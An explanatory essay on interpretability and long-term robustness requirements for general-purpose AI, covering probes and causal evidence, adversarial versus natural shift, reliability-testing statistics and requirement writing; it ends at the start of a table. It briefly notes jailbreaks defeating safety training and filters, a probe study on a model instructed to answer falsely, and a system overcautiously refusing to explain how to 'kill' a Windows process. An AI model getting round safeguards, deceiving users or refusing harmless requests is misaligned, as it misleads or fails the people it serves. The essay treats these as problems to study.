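# Interpretability and long-term robustness requirements for general-purpose AI systems

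## What general-purpose systems, interpretability and robustness are

A general-purpose AI system uses one model to perform many kinds of task, including tasks its makers did not list in advance. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, for example, draft letters, translate, write code and answer questions about medicine. Interpretability is the study of what such a model has learned and how it computes its outputs, rather than of the outputs alone. Robustness means keeping to specified acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change. Both ideas are older than general-purpose systems and are easier to understand first in a model that performs a single task.

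### One task and many tasks

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, adapted an image-recognition network to count objects. Every input is a picture of black squares and rectangles on a grid, and every output is a whole number from 1 to 10. The only measure of success is the share of pictures the network counts correctly, which reached 100% on both the training pictures and those held back for testing. That score is a good guide to how the network will perform on more pictures of the same kind.

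A general-purpose model can take any text as input, and often images or files as well, and its output may be an essay or a command to another program. No single score measures how well it does all of this. Such a model is usually built on a foundation model, the term Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Training generally uses self-supervision, in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. Developers can adapt the model by training it further on examples of one task (fine-tuning) or by giving it written instructions. The paper's example is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which performed passably on many tasks it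 had not been explicitly trained to do.

Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects. A hospital and a law firm that build on the same foundation model may therefore share a fault. Evaluation also becomes harder, because the foundation model is adapted to specific tasks only later, and its general scores don't show how well it will serve either organization.

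### What people mean by interpretability

People who ask for an interpretable model may want quite different things. In *Interpretability requirements*, a guidance page on safety-critical systems, Ward contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one that cannot tolerate any accident and so needs to predict how the model will behave.

The patient and the doctor want to know what in this scan led to the flag. A common technique is input attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the result, often shown as a heat map. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, so the heat map can stay much the same when the model changes.

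The hospital's concern is prediction. It needs to know what the tool will do with scans it has not yet processed, perhaps from a new machine. Barez and colleagues propose a direct test of whether an explanation helps with this: ask people to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation, and compare. The gain is

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

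An account that fully satisfies the patient can score zero.

A researcher may instead want a description of the computation, meaning the internal steps that turn pixels into a flag. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that Barez and colleagues focus on, aims to provide this. It could give the deepest understanding, but a correct description is often partial because other pathways in the network may contribute to the same behaviour. Researchers who have located a mechanism also cannot always control what the model does.

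According to Ward, end users mostly need explanations of individual decisions, while developers mostly need to understand the model's overall logic so that they can foresee and correct its errors. A contract that requires only "an interpretable model" doesn't specify who the explanations are for or what they must explain. The supplier could deliver heat maps, and the hospital would still not know how the tool behaves on the new machine.

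### Activations, features, circuits and probes

Research on a model's internals has its own small vocabulary.

**Activations** are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. The counting network divides its picture into patches and passes them through 12 layers. At each layer it holds 768 numbers for every patch.

A **feature** is a pattern in the activations that stands for one concept. It is often a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions across many activations. Researchers have found a direction in language models associated with refusing a request. Adding it to the activations pushes the model towards refusal, and subtracting it pushes the model away. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be the only way the model represents refusal. Researchers look for directions because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated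 concepts. One possible explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

A **circuit** is the set of internal components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model should predict C, because C followed B earlier. In a small two-layer model, two components produce this prediction. The first copies information about each item to the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. When the model reaches the second B, the other component matches it to that trace, retrieves C from the same position and raises C's probability as the next item. When researchers disable the second component, the model gets worse at learning from patterns in its input. Larger models solve the same problem with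 more complicated mechanisms.

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Huang and Chang trained probes to recover the number of objects from the counting network's activations at each layer. If a probe predicts the count accurately on new pictures, that layer's activations contain information about the count.

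### Correlational and causal evidence

A probe's accuracy shows only that certain activations correlate with a certain property. Causal evidence comes from changing the activations and observing whether the output changes. The counting network is an example of how much the two kinds of evidence can differ.

Huang and Chang used activation patching. They ran the network on a picture with two objects and on the same picture with one object removed. Then they copied the activations at a chosen location from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed. In the middle layers, copying the activations of a single object could flip the answer from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the total count from those activations poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the object patches with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those activations no longer affected the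 answer. By then the network had apparently moved the information elsewhere and no longer used what remained in the object patches. Someone relying only on the probes would have picked the wrong layer as the place where the network counts.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) sorts such evidence using a scheme from causal inference, with refusal as a worked example. Let $h$ be the activations at some layer and $y$ the model's decision to refuse or comply.

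- Association asks whether knowing $h$ helps to predict $y$, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. A positive answer shows that refusal is decodable from this layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, since some earlier concept may influence both.
- Intervention sets the activations to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with $p(y)$. A difference shows that a change here alters refusal under the conditions tested. It leaves open whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect survives a new jailbreak, a prompt crafted to defeat the model's safeguards.
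- A counterfactual concerns one particular case: for this prompt, which did get past the safeguards, what change in the activations would have produced a refusal? An answer holds for that prompt, and extending it to others takes a further model of how the parts of the network depend on one another.

Evidence at one level does not license a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues find that published work often makes the leap anyway.

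The gap also appears in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B, an openly available Google model, to answer factual questions wrongly, and studied a probe for truthfulness on it. They broke the model's activations down into thousands of features and ranked these twice, by how strongly each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The flips did not make the model honest, since in a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers went from True to False and only 4 went the other way. The study covers one model on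 one narrow task.

Interventions can also mislead. If researchers remove some information and nothing changes, the model may still have been using it, because a redundant pathway can take over. Some purposes don't need causal evidence. Barez and colleagues accept probes as alarms, since an alarm only has to go off at the right time. But a probe's accuracy as an alarm doesn't explain why the model misbehaves.

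### Robustness, natural and adversarial

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 publications on robustness and treats it as specific to a condition, which any claim of robustness has to name. For example, an image classifier may keep a required accuracy when a tester adds random noise of a stated strength to the pictures, but that result does not establish how accurate it is under blur, fog or a change of lighting.

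Conditions fall into two broad groups. The first is natural changes, which happen without anyone trying to make the system fail. The general term is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs developers used to build or test a model and those it receives in use. For language models, *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) gives the examples of typing errors and characters garbled when software converts a scanned page into text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) adds very long inputs and conversations with many turns, both known to be difficult for language models.

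An attacker finds adversarial changes by searching for edits, often small ones, that make the model fail. Testers therefore start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do.

Robustness to accidental errors and robustness to deliberate attacks require different evidence. A tester can estimate how often typing errors cause failures by running the system on a representative sample of real messages. But a low average failure rate is weak evidence that the system can withstand an attacker, who needs only one input that works and can then reuse it.

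Nor does success against one family carry over to the other, as a well-known problem in image recognition illustrates. In a collection of bird photographs called Waterbirds, the task is to separate water birds from land birds, and in the training pictures the kind of bird strongly correlates with the background. A classifier can score well by leaning on the background, and then fail on a water bird photographed on land. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse a simplified version with two features, which here can stand for the bird and the background. The classifier's accuracy on a group of pictures is

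$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{m_1 + s\,\tau\, m_2}{\sqrt{2(m_1 + \tau^2 m_2)}}\right)\right).$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how easily the bird and the background separate the two classes, and $\tau$ is the weight the classifier gives to the background relative to the bird. The sign $s$ is $+1$ when the background is the usual one for that bird and $-1$ when it is not, and erf is a standard function that rises from −1 to 1. For example, if $m_1 = 1$, $m_2 = 4$ and $\tau = 0.5$, accuracy is 98% on the usual pairings and 24% on the unusual ones. If 95 of every 100 training pictures show the usual pairing, overall training accuracy is about 95%, but it is only 61% on a test set with equal numbers of both.

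Adversarial training, the usual defence against deliberate attack, adds small hostile changes to the training data. In many cases this increases the classifier's reliance on the background. When Wang and colleagues applied strong perturbations to heavily skewed data, the classifier shifted towards whichever feature was easier to separate, which would be the background with the values above. They also found that one common type of perturbation reduced the reliance on background when the link between bird and background was only moderate, and even in heavily skewed data if the bird itself was easy to recognise. Their mathematical analysis covers simple linear classifiers on artificial data, so the size of the effect in a large model is an open question. Still, a certificate that the classifier is "robust", issued after a test with hostile perturbations, could be accurate without showing whether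 the classifier recognises water birds on land. Robustness is similarly uneven in language models. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026), a model that withstands the substitution of individual words or word fragments can remain vulnerable to paraphrases or to changes of single characters.

### What "long-term" adds

Everything so far concerns one model at one time, but a requirement for long-term robustness has to hold as circumstances change. Some of these changes happen outside the system. New words, products and laws appear, and people bring the system new kinds of work, so its inputs become less like those in the original test. Bommasani and colleagues found that adapting a model trained on broad data improves robustness to many kinds of shift, but they did not expect it to solve extrapolation across time.

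The model also changes when developers retrain it or replace it with a successor, often under the same product name. Existing evaluations then apply to an earlier version. Barez and colleagues point out that the mechanism behind a behaviour can change while the measured behaviour stays the same, which is a less visible risk for interpretability. A circuit that researchers mapped months ago may no longer produce the model's answers, even if every test score has held steady.

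Finally, people adapt to the system. Users learn which phrasings get results and come to trust it with tasks that nobody has tested it on. Attackers look for ways around each new defence. Strengthening a model against one class of attack sometimes makes it more vulnerable to another.

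## Why wider use demands more evidence

People use a general-purpose system more often than a single-task tool, and for more kinds of work. Heavier use leads to more failures even if the system gets no worse, and more varied use makes it harder to find out how often the system fails and at which tasks. Two further difficulties are that many applications inherit the faults of one model and that many outputs have no single correct answer.

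### More uses, more failures

Let $p$ be the probability that one use of a model ends in a specified kind of failure, such as recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. Over $N$ uses, the expected number of failures is $pN$. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, a hospital that tries out the model on 1,000 patient messages should expect 0.1 failures. If a billion people each use the same model once a day, the expected number is 100,000 failures every day.

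The hospital's trial will probably look perfect. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, an analysis from NASA, give the probability of at least one failure in $n$ uses as

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

provided that $p$ stays constant. For 1,000 messages this comes to about 9.5%, so roughly nine such trials in ten would end without a single failure. A clean trial is therefore very weak evidence about what would happen at national scale.

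Aviation safety requirements take total use into account. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operational life of all airplanes of a given type. That life is 100 million to a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, which leads to a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

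Wider use raises the total expected harm without changing the risk to any one person. A patient who asks a single question faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous reply whether the service has a thousand users or a billion. If she accepts that risk, the size of the service gives her no reason to want more evidence, but it does give one to anyone responsible for the total harm, such as the developer, an insurer or a regulator. The public may also judge by totals. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought a tenfold improvement on human drivers would be far from enough. Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and he thought even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster.

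Heavy use also exposes rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. No trial would find such a fault, but with 1.8 million copies running continuously it would appear about once a day. The operator learns from this only if someone recognises the error and reports it, and by then users have already encountered it.

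### Many contexts and one average

Suppose a tester draws $n$ uses at random from one context, meaning one kind of task for one kind of user in one setting, and finds no failures. If the true failure probability were $p$, a clean result would have probability $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. The tester wants this probability to be no more than 5%, so that a system that fails as often as $p$ would rarely pass. Setting $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ gives

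$$n = \frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 tests if they decide in advance to tolerate one failure.

Now suppose the system serves 200 contexts and the limit applies to each of them. Running 30,000 tests in each takes 6 million tests. Each context exactly at the limit still has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if all 200 were at the limit, about 10 would pass. To be 95% confident in all 200 results together, the tester can divide the allowed 5% chance of error equally, which gives each context 0.025%. Each context then needs $\ln(200/0.05)/p$ tests, or about 83,000.

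| Claim at 95% confidence, limit 1 in 10,000 | Clean tests per context | Total |
|---|---:|---:|
| One context | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 contexts, jointly | 46,000 | 230,000 |
| 200 contexts, each on its own | 30,000 | 6.0 million |
| 200 contexts, jointly | 83,000 | 16.6 million |

Reviewing 16.6 million outputs at one minute each would take one person about 160 years of full-time work. Researchers try to forecast rare failures from smaller samples, but these forecasts replace some of the tests with an assumption about how failures are distributed.

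A tester can avoid most of this work by making a weaker claim. If the requirement concerns only the average over all uses, 30,000 tests drawn at random from real traffic are enough, whether that traffic spans one context or 200. But a good average can hide a group of users for whom the system works badly.

Suppose 0.5% of uses are questions about medicines in a language the developers rarely tested, and the system fails on 2% of them. If it never fails elsewhere, its overall failure rate is $0.005 \times 0.02$, or 1 in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 uses would include about 15 of these questions and have a 74% chance of containing no failures. If it contained none, the tester could correctly claim with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, even though the system fails on 2% of these questions.

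If the tester had known where to look, 150 tests on those questions would have had a 95% chance of exposing the problem. So the tester mainly needed to know which groups to test separately.

Tests in one context could count towards another if the model handled both in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini saw no basis for assuming this with conventional software. The reliability that users experience varies considerably between sites, and engineers had no method for predicting it in one environment from results in another. In much of engineering, a structure that survives a heavy load can be trusted with a lighter one. Software lacks that continuity because its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events. A trained model may behave more smoothly than the hand-written programs Littlewood and Strigini were discussing, but this needs evidence, since the simplified bird classifier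 described earlier failed on most birds against unusual backgrounds.

### Faults that applications share

Foundation models work well for so many tasks that developers have an incentive to build on the same few. Bommasani and colleagues call the result homogenization. It mainly affects how failures cluster, which cannot be seen from the expected number of failures.

Suppose 100 organizations each use an application that has a 1% chance of containing the same serious fault. If they developed their applications separately, the chance that ten or more had the fault would be well under one in a million. If all 100 applications rest on one model and the fault would lie in that model, there is a 1% chance that every organization has it. On average, one organization is affected in both cases, but a hospital network or a government that could cope with one faulty application may be unable to cope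 with a hundred at once. A shared model also attracts attackers, since a method that works on it may work on every application. Bommasani and colleagues describe foundation models as a single point of failure for this reason, and compare their position to that of an operating system.

Shared faults also make it less useful to have one application check another's answers, because the value of the check depends on the two failing on different inputs. Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable in a similar way, by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Butler and Finelli show why this was attractive. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs.

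Experiments did not support the assumption of independence. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others. One version's failure suggests that the input is hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

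Separate authors wrote those versions, but two applications built on the same foundation model share training data and parameters. An organization that uses one application to check the other therefore has even less reason to count their agreement as independent confirmation.

Sharing a foundation model also has advantages, because a repair or a careful evaluation can benefit every application built on it. Some faults may also disappear when a developer adapts the model. How many survive has to be measured, since the argument from inheritance doesn't settle it. Homogenization is therefore a stronger reason to demand strong evidence about the shared model than to demand more evidence about each application separately, except where one application is supposed to protect against another's mistakes.

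### Outputs with no single correct answer

Every calculation so far has assumed that the tester can recognise a failure. This is easy with the object-counting network, because each picture has one correct count, but it is harder with a summary or a piece of advice.

Patro, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems*, trace the difficulty to the degree of freedom in output, which they define as the maximum number of values that can vary independently in the output for a given input. This number is small and fixed for a classifier. For a program that summarises a document by selecting sentences from it, the number depends on the document's length. For a system that composes its own text, the number is very large, and nobody can fix it in advance.

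Their examples show how this makes testing harder. Hungarian has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so an older rule-based translator renders a sentence about a clever doctor as "He/She is very smart", while a neural one may produce "He is very smart". In another example, a program rewriting a text about two contestants adds that one of them had a strong chance "as expected", which the original did not say. Each output is fluent and mostly right, and two competent reviewers could disagree about whether it is a failure. Refusals create a similar problem. A system that declines to explain how to "kill" a Windows process, the ordinary term for stopping a program, avoids giving a harmful answer but fails to help its user.

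An imperfect judge changes the arithmetic. If reviewers notice only half of the real failures, 30,000 apparently clean tests support a limit of 1 in 5,000 and no longer 1 in 10,000. In general, if reviewers catch a share $s$ of failures, the limit that a clean result supports becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{sn}.$$

Reviewers can also reject good outputs by mistake. If they wrongly reject one good output in 1,000, they will report about 30 failures in 30,000 tests of a perfect system. Someone then has to re-examine each reported failure, and the result depends on that person's judgement.

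Patro and colleagues argue from worked examples and a literature review, so their comparison does not measure how much harder open-ended systems are to test. Freedom in output is different from breadth of use. A neural translator for a single pair of languages has a narrow use but very free output, while a general-purpose model that may answer only "yes" or "no" has a broad use but little freedom in output. Some free outputs are also easy to check, such as code for sorting a list, which a tester can run. Testing is hardest when a system has both broad use and free output, because the operator must define failure for each of many kinds of work, and some of those definitions will rest on judgement.

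### How far testing can go

If a system is used a billion times a day and its operator wants no more than one serious failure a day, the probability of failure per use must be no more than one in a billion. By the formula above, showing this for a single context takes 3 billion tests without a failure. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced similarly strict requirements decades ago, and several concluded that testing alone could not show that a system met them.

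Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and a test with 10,000 copies would take about 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a period of perfect operation. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, the probability that a system will run for a further time $t$ without failing, after a time $t_0$ without failures, is

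$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half, and the chance of a million more is about 0.1%. Finding and repairing faults during the test does not solve this problem, because repairs bring diminishing returns. Frequent faults show up early, and the ones that remain are rarer and take longer to find. In one debugging record that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, testing time increased nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures increased less than fourfold.

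These results need adjusting for a chat assistant. Testers generally have to run a flight computer, which receives ten or more inputs a second, for as long as it would fly, but they can send an assistant many requests in parallel. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly, but they set this case aside because engineers do not usually class such systems as real-time. For an assistant, the number of tests and the quality of the judging are bigger obstacles than time. At one cent each, 3 billion tests would cost $30 million for one context. A judge that wrongly rejected one good output in a million would also produce 3,000 false alarms, and testers would have to look for any real failure among them.

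Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, made much the same observation when they returned to their paper about 20 years after writing it. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the method of judging whether an output was correct. They stood by their basic message but objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit for all software. The reliability a tester can show depends on the system, the evidence available and the confidence required. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, found that engineers could quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but were unlikely to find it practical in every case. Standards were therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only followed a standard might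 miss opportunities to reduce risk.

Tests alone are therefore not enough for very demanding requirements. For an everyday application with a failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000, though, about 3,000 well-chosen and well-judged tests per context may be enough, and the classic results are not a reason to avoid relying on them.

### Whether interpretability can supply the rest

Aircraft engineers supplement testing with knowledge of the design. They examine how they built the system, form a justified belief that it contains few or no faults, and then test it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an engineer who is 95% confident that the design has no faults, and who then sees $n$ hours without a failure, can expect about $10n$ more. A new aircraft type also needs less assurance in its first year, when few are flying, than over its whole life. If the first year requires confidence over 100,000 hours,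 10,000 hours of testing without a failure is enough, and each year of operation without failures then supports confidence in the next. This argument depends on future use resembling past use.

Engineers rely on a nearly complete understanding of their systems. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for a trained model, whose developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples. They recommend trusting the model less and surrounding it with simpler systems that check what it does, rather than relying on interpretability in the same way. In the hospital, an ordinary program could compare every dose in a reply with the pharmacy's maximum and block anything above it. Its designers can test and inspect that program thoroughly without having to understand the model. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar, older rule from the British nuclear industry. Its guidelines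 did not allow a plant's designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so the designers had to add separate safety mechanisms.

As Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, guards need a well-defined requirement, since otherwise nothing can recognise an error. A guard can check a dose against a maximum, but a misleading summary of a patient's history breaks no rule that a simple program could check. This limitation matters especially for general-purpose systems, because the weak specification that makes their open-ended outputs hard to test also makes them hard to guard.

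A developer's track record also provides limited evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after $n$ successes in $n$ projects, an observer who began with no opinion should estimate the next project's chance of success as $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92%, which is far too low for a system that must almost never fail. Mathematical proof gives more certainty, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

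Interpretability could do what design knowledge does in aviation only if it justified high confidence that a specified fault is absent in every context the claim covers. The partial circuits and correlational probes described earlier fall far short of that. Butler and Finelli's work suggests a further reason for caution. They found that a model of a system's internal structure, in their case several software versions voting on the output, could not replace the long test. The model required an estimate of how often the versions failed together, and only an equally long test could provide it. A claim that some internal feature always appears before dangerous advice has a similar weakness, because someone must show that it holds in contexts no one has yet examined.

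Interpretability is more likely to succeed at more modest tasks. It might show that the model processes one group's questions differently from the rest, which would help a tester decide where to use those 150 tests. It might reveal that the model relies on different mechanisms in two contexts, so that results from one should not be treated as evidence about the other. After a failure, it might help a team find other inputs likely to trigger the same fault. These uses don't require a complete account of the model, and ordinary tests can check each finding.

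Explanations could also help reviewers assess the reasons for an output as well as the output itself, which they would most want to do where no one can fully define failure. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the model performed. Patro and colleagues consider established explanation methods both plausible and faithful for simpler systems with fixed outputs. They report that language models also explain their own answers very plausibly, but that several studies have found these explanations unfaithful.

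### Stakes, broad training and restricted use

One could object that the seriousness of a system's uses matters far more than their variety. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), the Alan Turing Institute's guide for the public sector, takes this approach to interpretability, telling project teams to look first at the type of application, its potential impact and the needs of its domain. A system that sorts handwritten staff feedback needs to be less interpretable than one that sorts safety risks at a security checkpoint. By the same reasoning, a cancer detector with a single task needs more scrutiny than a chatbot that writes limericks, quiz questions and birthday cards.

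This is correct as far as it goes. If $c_i$ is the harm that one failure causes in context $i$, the expected harm is

$$\sum_i N_i\,p_i\,c_i,$$

and adding contexts in which $c_i$ is close to zero changes little. But the operator of a general-purpose system often does not know the values in this sum. Leslie's procedure starts from the system's purpose and setting, and a general assistant has no single purpose or setting. If one in every thousand uses of the billion-a-day service concerns a medical decision, the service handles a million medical decisions a day, even if its makers thought of it as a writing aid. Stakes determine how strict a requirement should be. Breadth adds to the number of contexts it must cover and makes the stakes themselves harder to discover.

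Bommasani and colleagues found that broad training improves robustness to many kinds of shift, which suggests that a general-purpose model may fail less often than a narrow one in the same job. However, the number of tests needed depends on the maximum failure rate the operator wants to claim. If that number is 30,000, a better model is more likely to pass, but the operator still has to run all the tests. Total failures can also rise if use grows faster than the failure rate falls. For example, if the failure rate falls tenfold while use rises a thousandfold, there will be a hundred times as many failures. Bommasani and colleagues also doubted that broad training would fully remove spurious correlations, such as the link between a bird and its background. Such correlations often cause a model to serve some groups badly even when its average performance is good.

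The failures that remain may also be harder to notice. Patro and colleagues compare two responses to a question about the benefits of a little-known health supplement. A traditional search engine returns nothing, or a few loosely related pages that the user can inspect. A language model may produce a confident, made-up answer. An evaluation that counts answered questions as successes would favour the language model.

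Restricting use is the most practical of the three replies. An operator who cuts the permitted contexts from 200 to 5 reduces the joint test from 16.6 million cases to about 230,000, and can define failure much more clearly for each context. This helps only if the restriction holds. The operator of a search engine can delete a dangerous page from its index, but according to Patro and colleagues nobody can yet guarantee a comparable block in a language model, where safety training and external filters often fail against jailbreaks. If users send 100,000 out-of-scope requests a day and a filter stops 99% of them, 1,000 still reach the model, in contexts that nobody has tested. The filter therefore needs its own failure limit and tests. An operator can avoid much of that work by letting the model only choose from a list of approved answers, but this gives up most of the flexibility that made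 a general-purpose system attractive.

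## Turning a range of uses into testable requirements

Someone has to decide what counts as working well enough for a general-purpose system, whether or not its operator restricts it to a few uses. A contract requirement for a "safe, robust and interpretable assistant" is too vague to test. Making it testable takes six steps: listing the uses and likely misuses, grouping them by consequence, writing a robustness claim for each group, turning each demand for interpretability into a question, naming the evidence and access needed, and stating what would reopen the conclusion.

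Suppose three products run on the same model. One is a chatbot for the public. Another is a tool, built by a software firm, that a hospital uses to draft discharge letters. The third is a coding agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, and it has permission to change the files of the company that runs it.

### Listing the uses and grouping them by consequence

The hospital can list its uses by asking the people who write letters, but the chat service has to discover its uses from records of real conversations. Its staff can read a sample, draw up a list, and then check the list against a fresh random sample. If 3,000 new conversations contain nothing outside the list, the operator can say with 95% confidence that unlisted uses make up less than about 1 in 1,000. On a service with a billion uses a day, there could still be close to a million unlisted uses daily. The list therefore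 needs an entry for everything else, with its own requirement.

Foreseeable misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. A doctor may sign a draft without reading it, and an employee may use the coding agent on customer data when the company set it up for test code. Developers working alone tend to miss such cases, and Owotogbe and colleagues recommend involving the people who use the system or are affected when it fails. A ward clerk, for instance, may know that scanned notes often arrive with the last line cut off.

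Uses belong in the same group if their failures would do similar harm to similar people and be about equally easy to correct. Such groups can include uses from different products. A question about a medicine dose in the public chat has more in common with a hospital letter than with a request for a limerick in the same chat. The dose question and the letter still need separate groups, because a doctor reviews the letter before anyone acts on it and nobody reviews the chat reply. The limericks may need no more than a way for users to complain.

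The requirement for each group must also specify whether its limit applies to the group's average or to every language, clinic or kind of user within it.

### Writing a robustness claim

A robustness claim specifies a system, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions under which it will maintain it, and the criterion for judging whether it has. "The letter tool is robust to messy notes" specifies none of these precisely enough to test.

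The object is what the tester will assess. Naming the model is rarely enough, because the hospital's tool also contains software that searches patient records, a letter template and a program that checks doses. A fault in any of them can put a wrong dose in a letter, so the claim should identify the version of each.

A testable requirement must describe behaviour that a judge can recognise. Reviewers could disagree about whether a letter is "accurate", but an ordinary program can check that every medicine and dose in it matches the patient's record.

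The conditions include what the claim excludes and why. The hospital might exclude deliberate attacks because only its own staff can write in patient records. That reason would no longer hold once the hospital began scanning in letters from outside.

The acceptance criterion depends on the kind of change. For natural changes, it can be a maximum failure rate with a confidence level, which together determine the number of tests. For attacks, a failure rate on randomly chosen inputs means little, so the criterion should be that the system withstands attackers with specified knowledge, tools and time. Passing shows only that the team testing the system did not succeed with those resources.

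A claim that a system avoids harm also needs to be paired with a claim that it is useful. Otherwise, a chat assistant that refuses every question about medicines would pass, because it would never state a dangerous dose. Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to compare other properties, such as accuracy, cost and fairness, before and after any change meant to improve robustness.

A practical way to check the wording is to give the claim to two testers separately. If they would run different tests, or could disagree about whether the same result passes, the claim needs more precise wording.

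### Asking questions that lead to a decision

An interpretability requirement should also specify who needs the explanation and, as Ward recommends, when they need it. An explanation may expose gaps in the data during development, or help a user contest a result during operation in a situation where the model is known to perform poorly.

The hospital could start by asking to "understand how the model handles doses", but it would be more useful to ask whether the dose in the draft comes from this patient's record or from the medicine's usual dose. The answer determines whether doctors can use the tool for patients on unusual doses.

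Once the hospital has written the question down, it may not need to look inside the model to answer it. Staff can change a dose in a test record from 5 mg to 2.5 mg and see whether the draft letter changes too. If it does, the hospital has causal evidence, from inputs and outputs alone, that the letter depends on the record in the cases tested. The test doesn't show the mechanism, but the hospital doesn't need to know it to make its decision.

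Other questions are harder to answer from the model's outputs alone. The chat service's operator might want to know whether the model handles dose questions the same way in Hungarian as in English, so that some English tests can count towards the Hungarian limit. Similar scores on a few hundred questions would not show this, because rare failures might still differ.

Each question also needs a default action for the operator to take if nobody can answer it. Without one, operators tend to mention the unanswered question in a report and launch the product anyway. For the chat service, the default is to test every language in full.

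### Evidence, access and reasons to reopen

The evidence available depends on what the assessor can reach. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- Black-box access lets an assessor send inputs and observe outputs.
- White-box access adds the model's parameters and activations.
- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

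The hospital's question about doses needs only the first. Comparing how the model processes two languages needs the second, and checking whether the test questions were in the training data needs the third. If the owner refuses an assessor's request for access, the assessor should state in the conclusion what they could not examine as a result.

White-box access does not guarantee that auditors can answer the question at hand. Owotogbe and colleagues advise auditors to use explanations of a model's behaviour only where they help with that question, and not to treat them as proof of what caused a failure.

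Finally, the requirement should list the events that would require reassessing the conclusion, which could include retraining, a new model version, a change of users or data, a serious failure and a newly published attack. One practitioner surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues cautioned against reassessment after every minor change. An operator can avoid this by specifying which part of the claim to reassess after each event. For example, a new letter template would require reassessing only the claim about letters, while a new version of the shared model would also require reassessing the claim about the coding agent.

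### One model, three sets of requirements

The table applies the six steps to one group of uses from each product. All the numbers are invented.

| | Public chat | Hospital letters | Coding agent |
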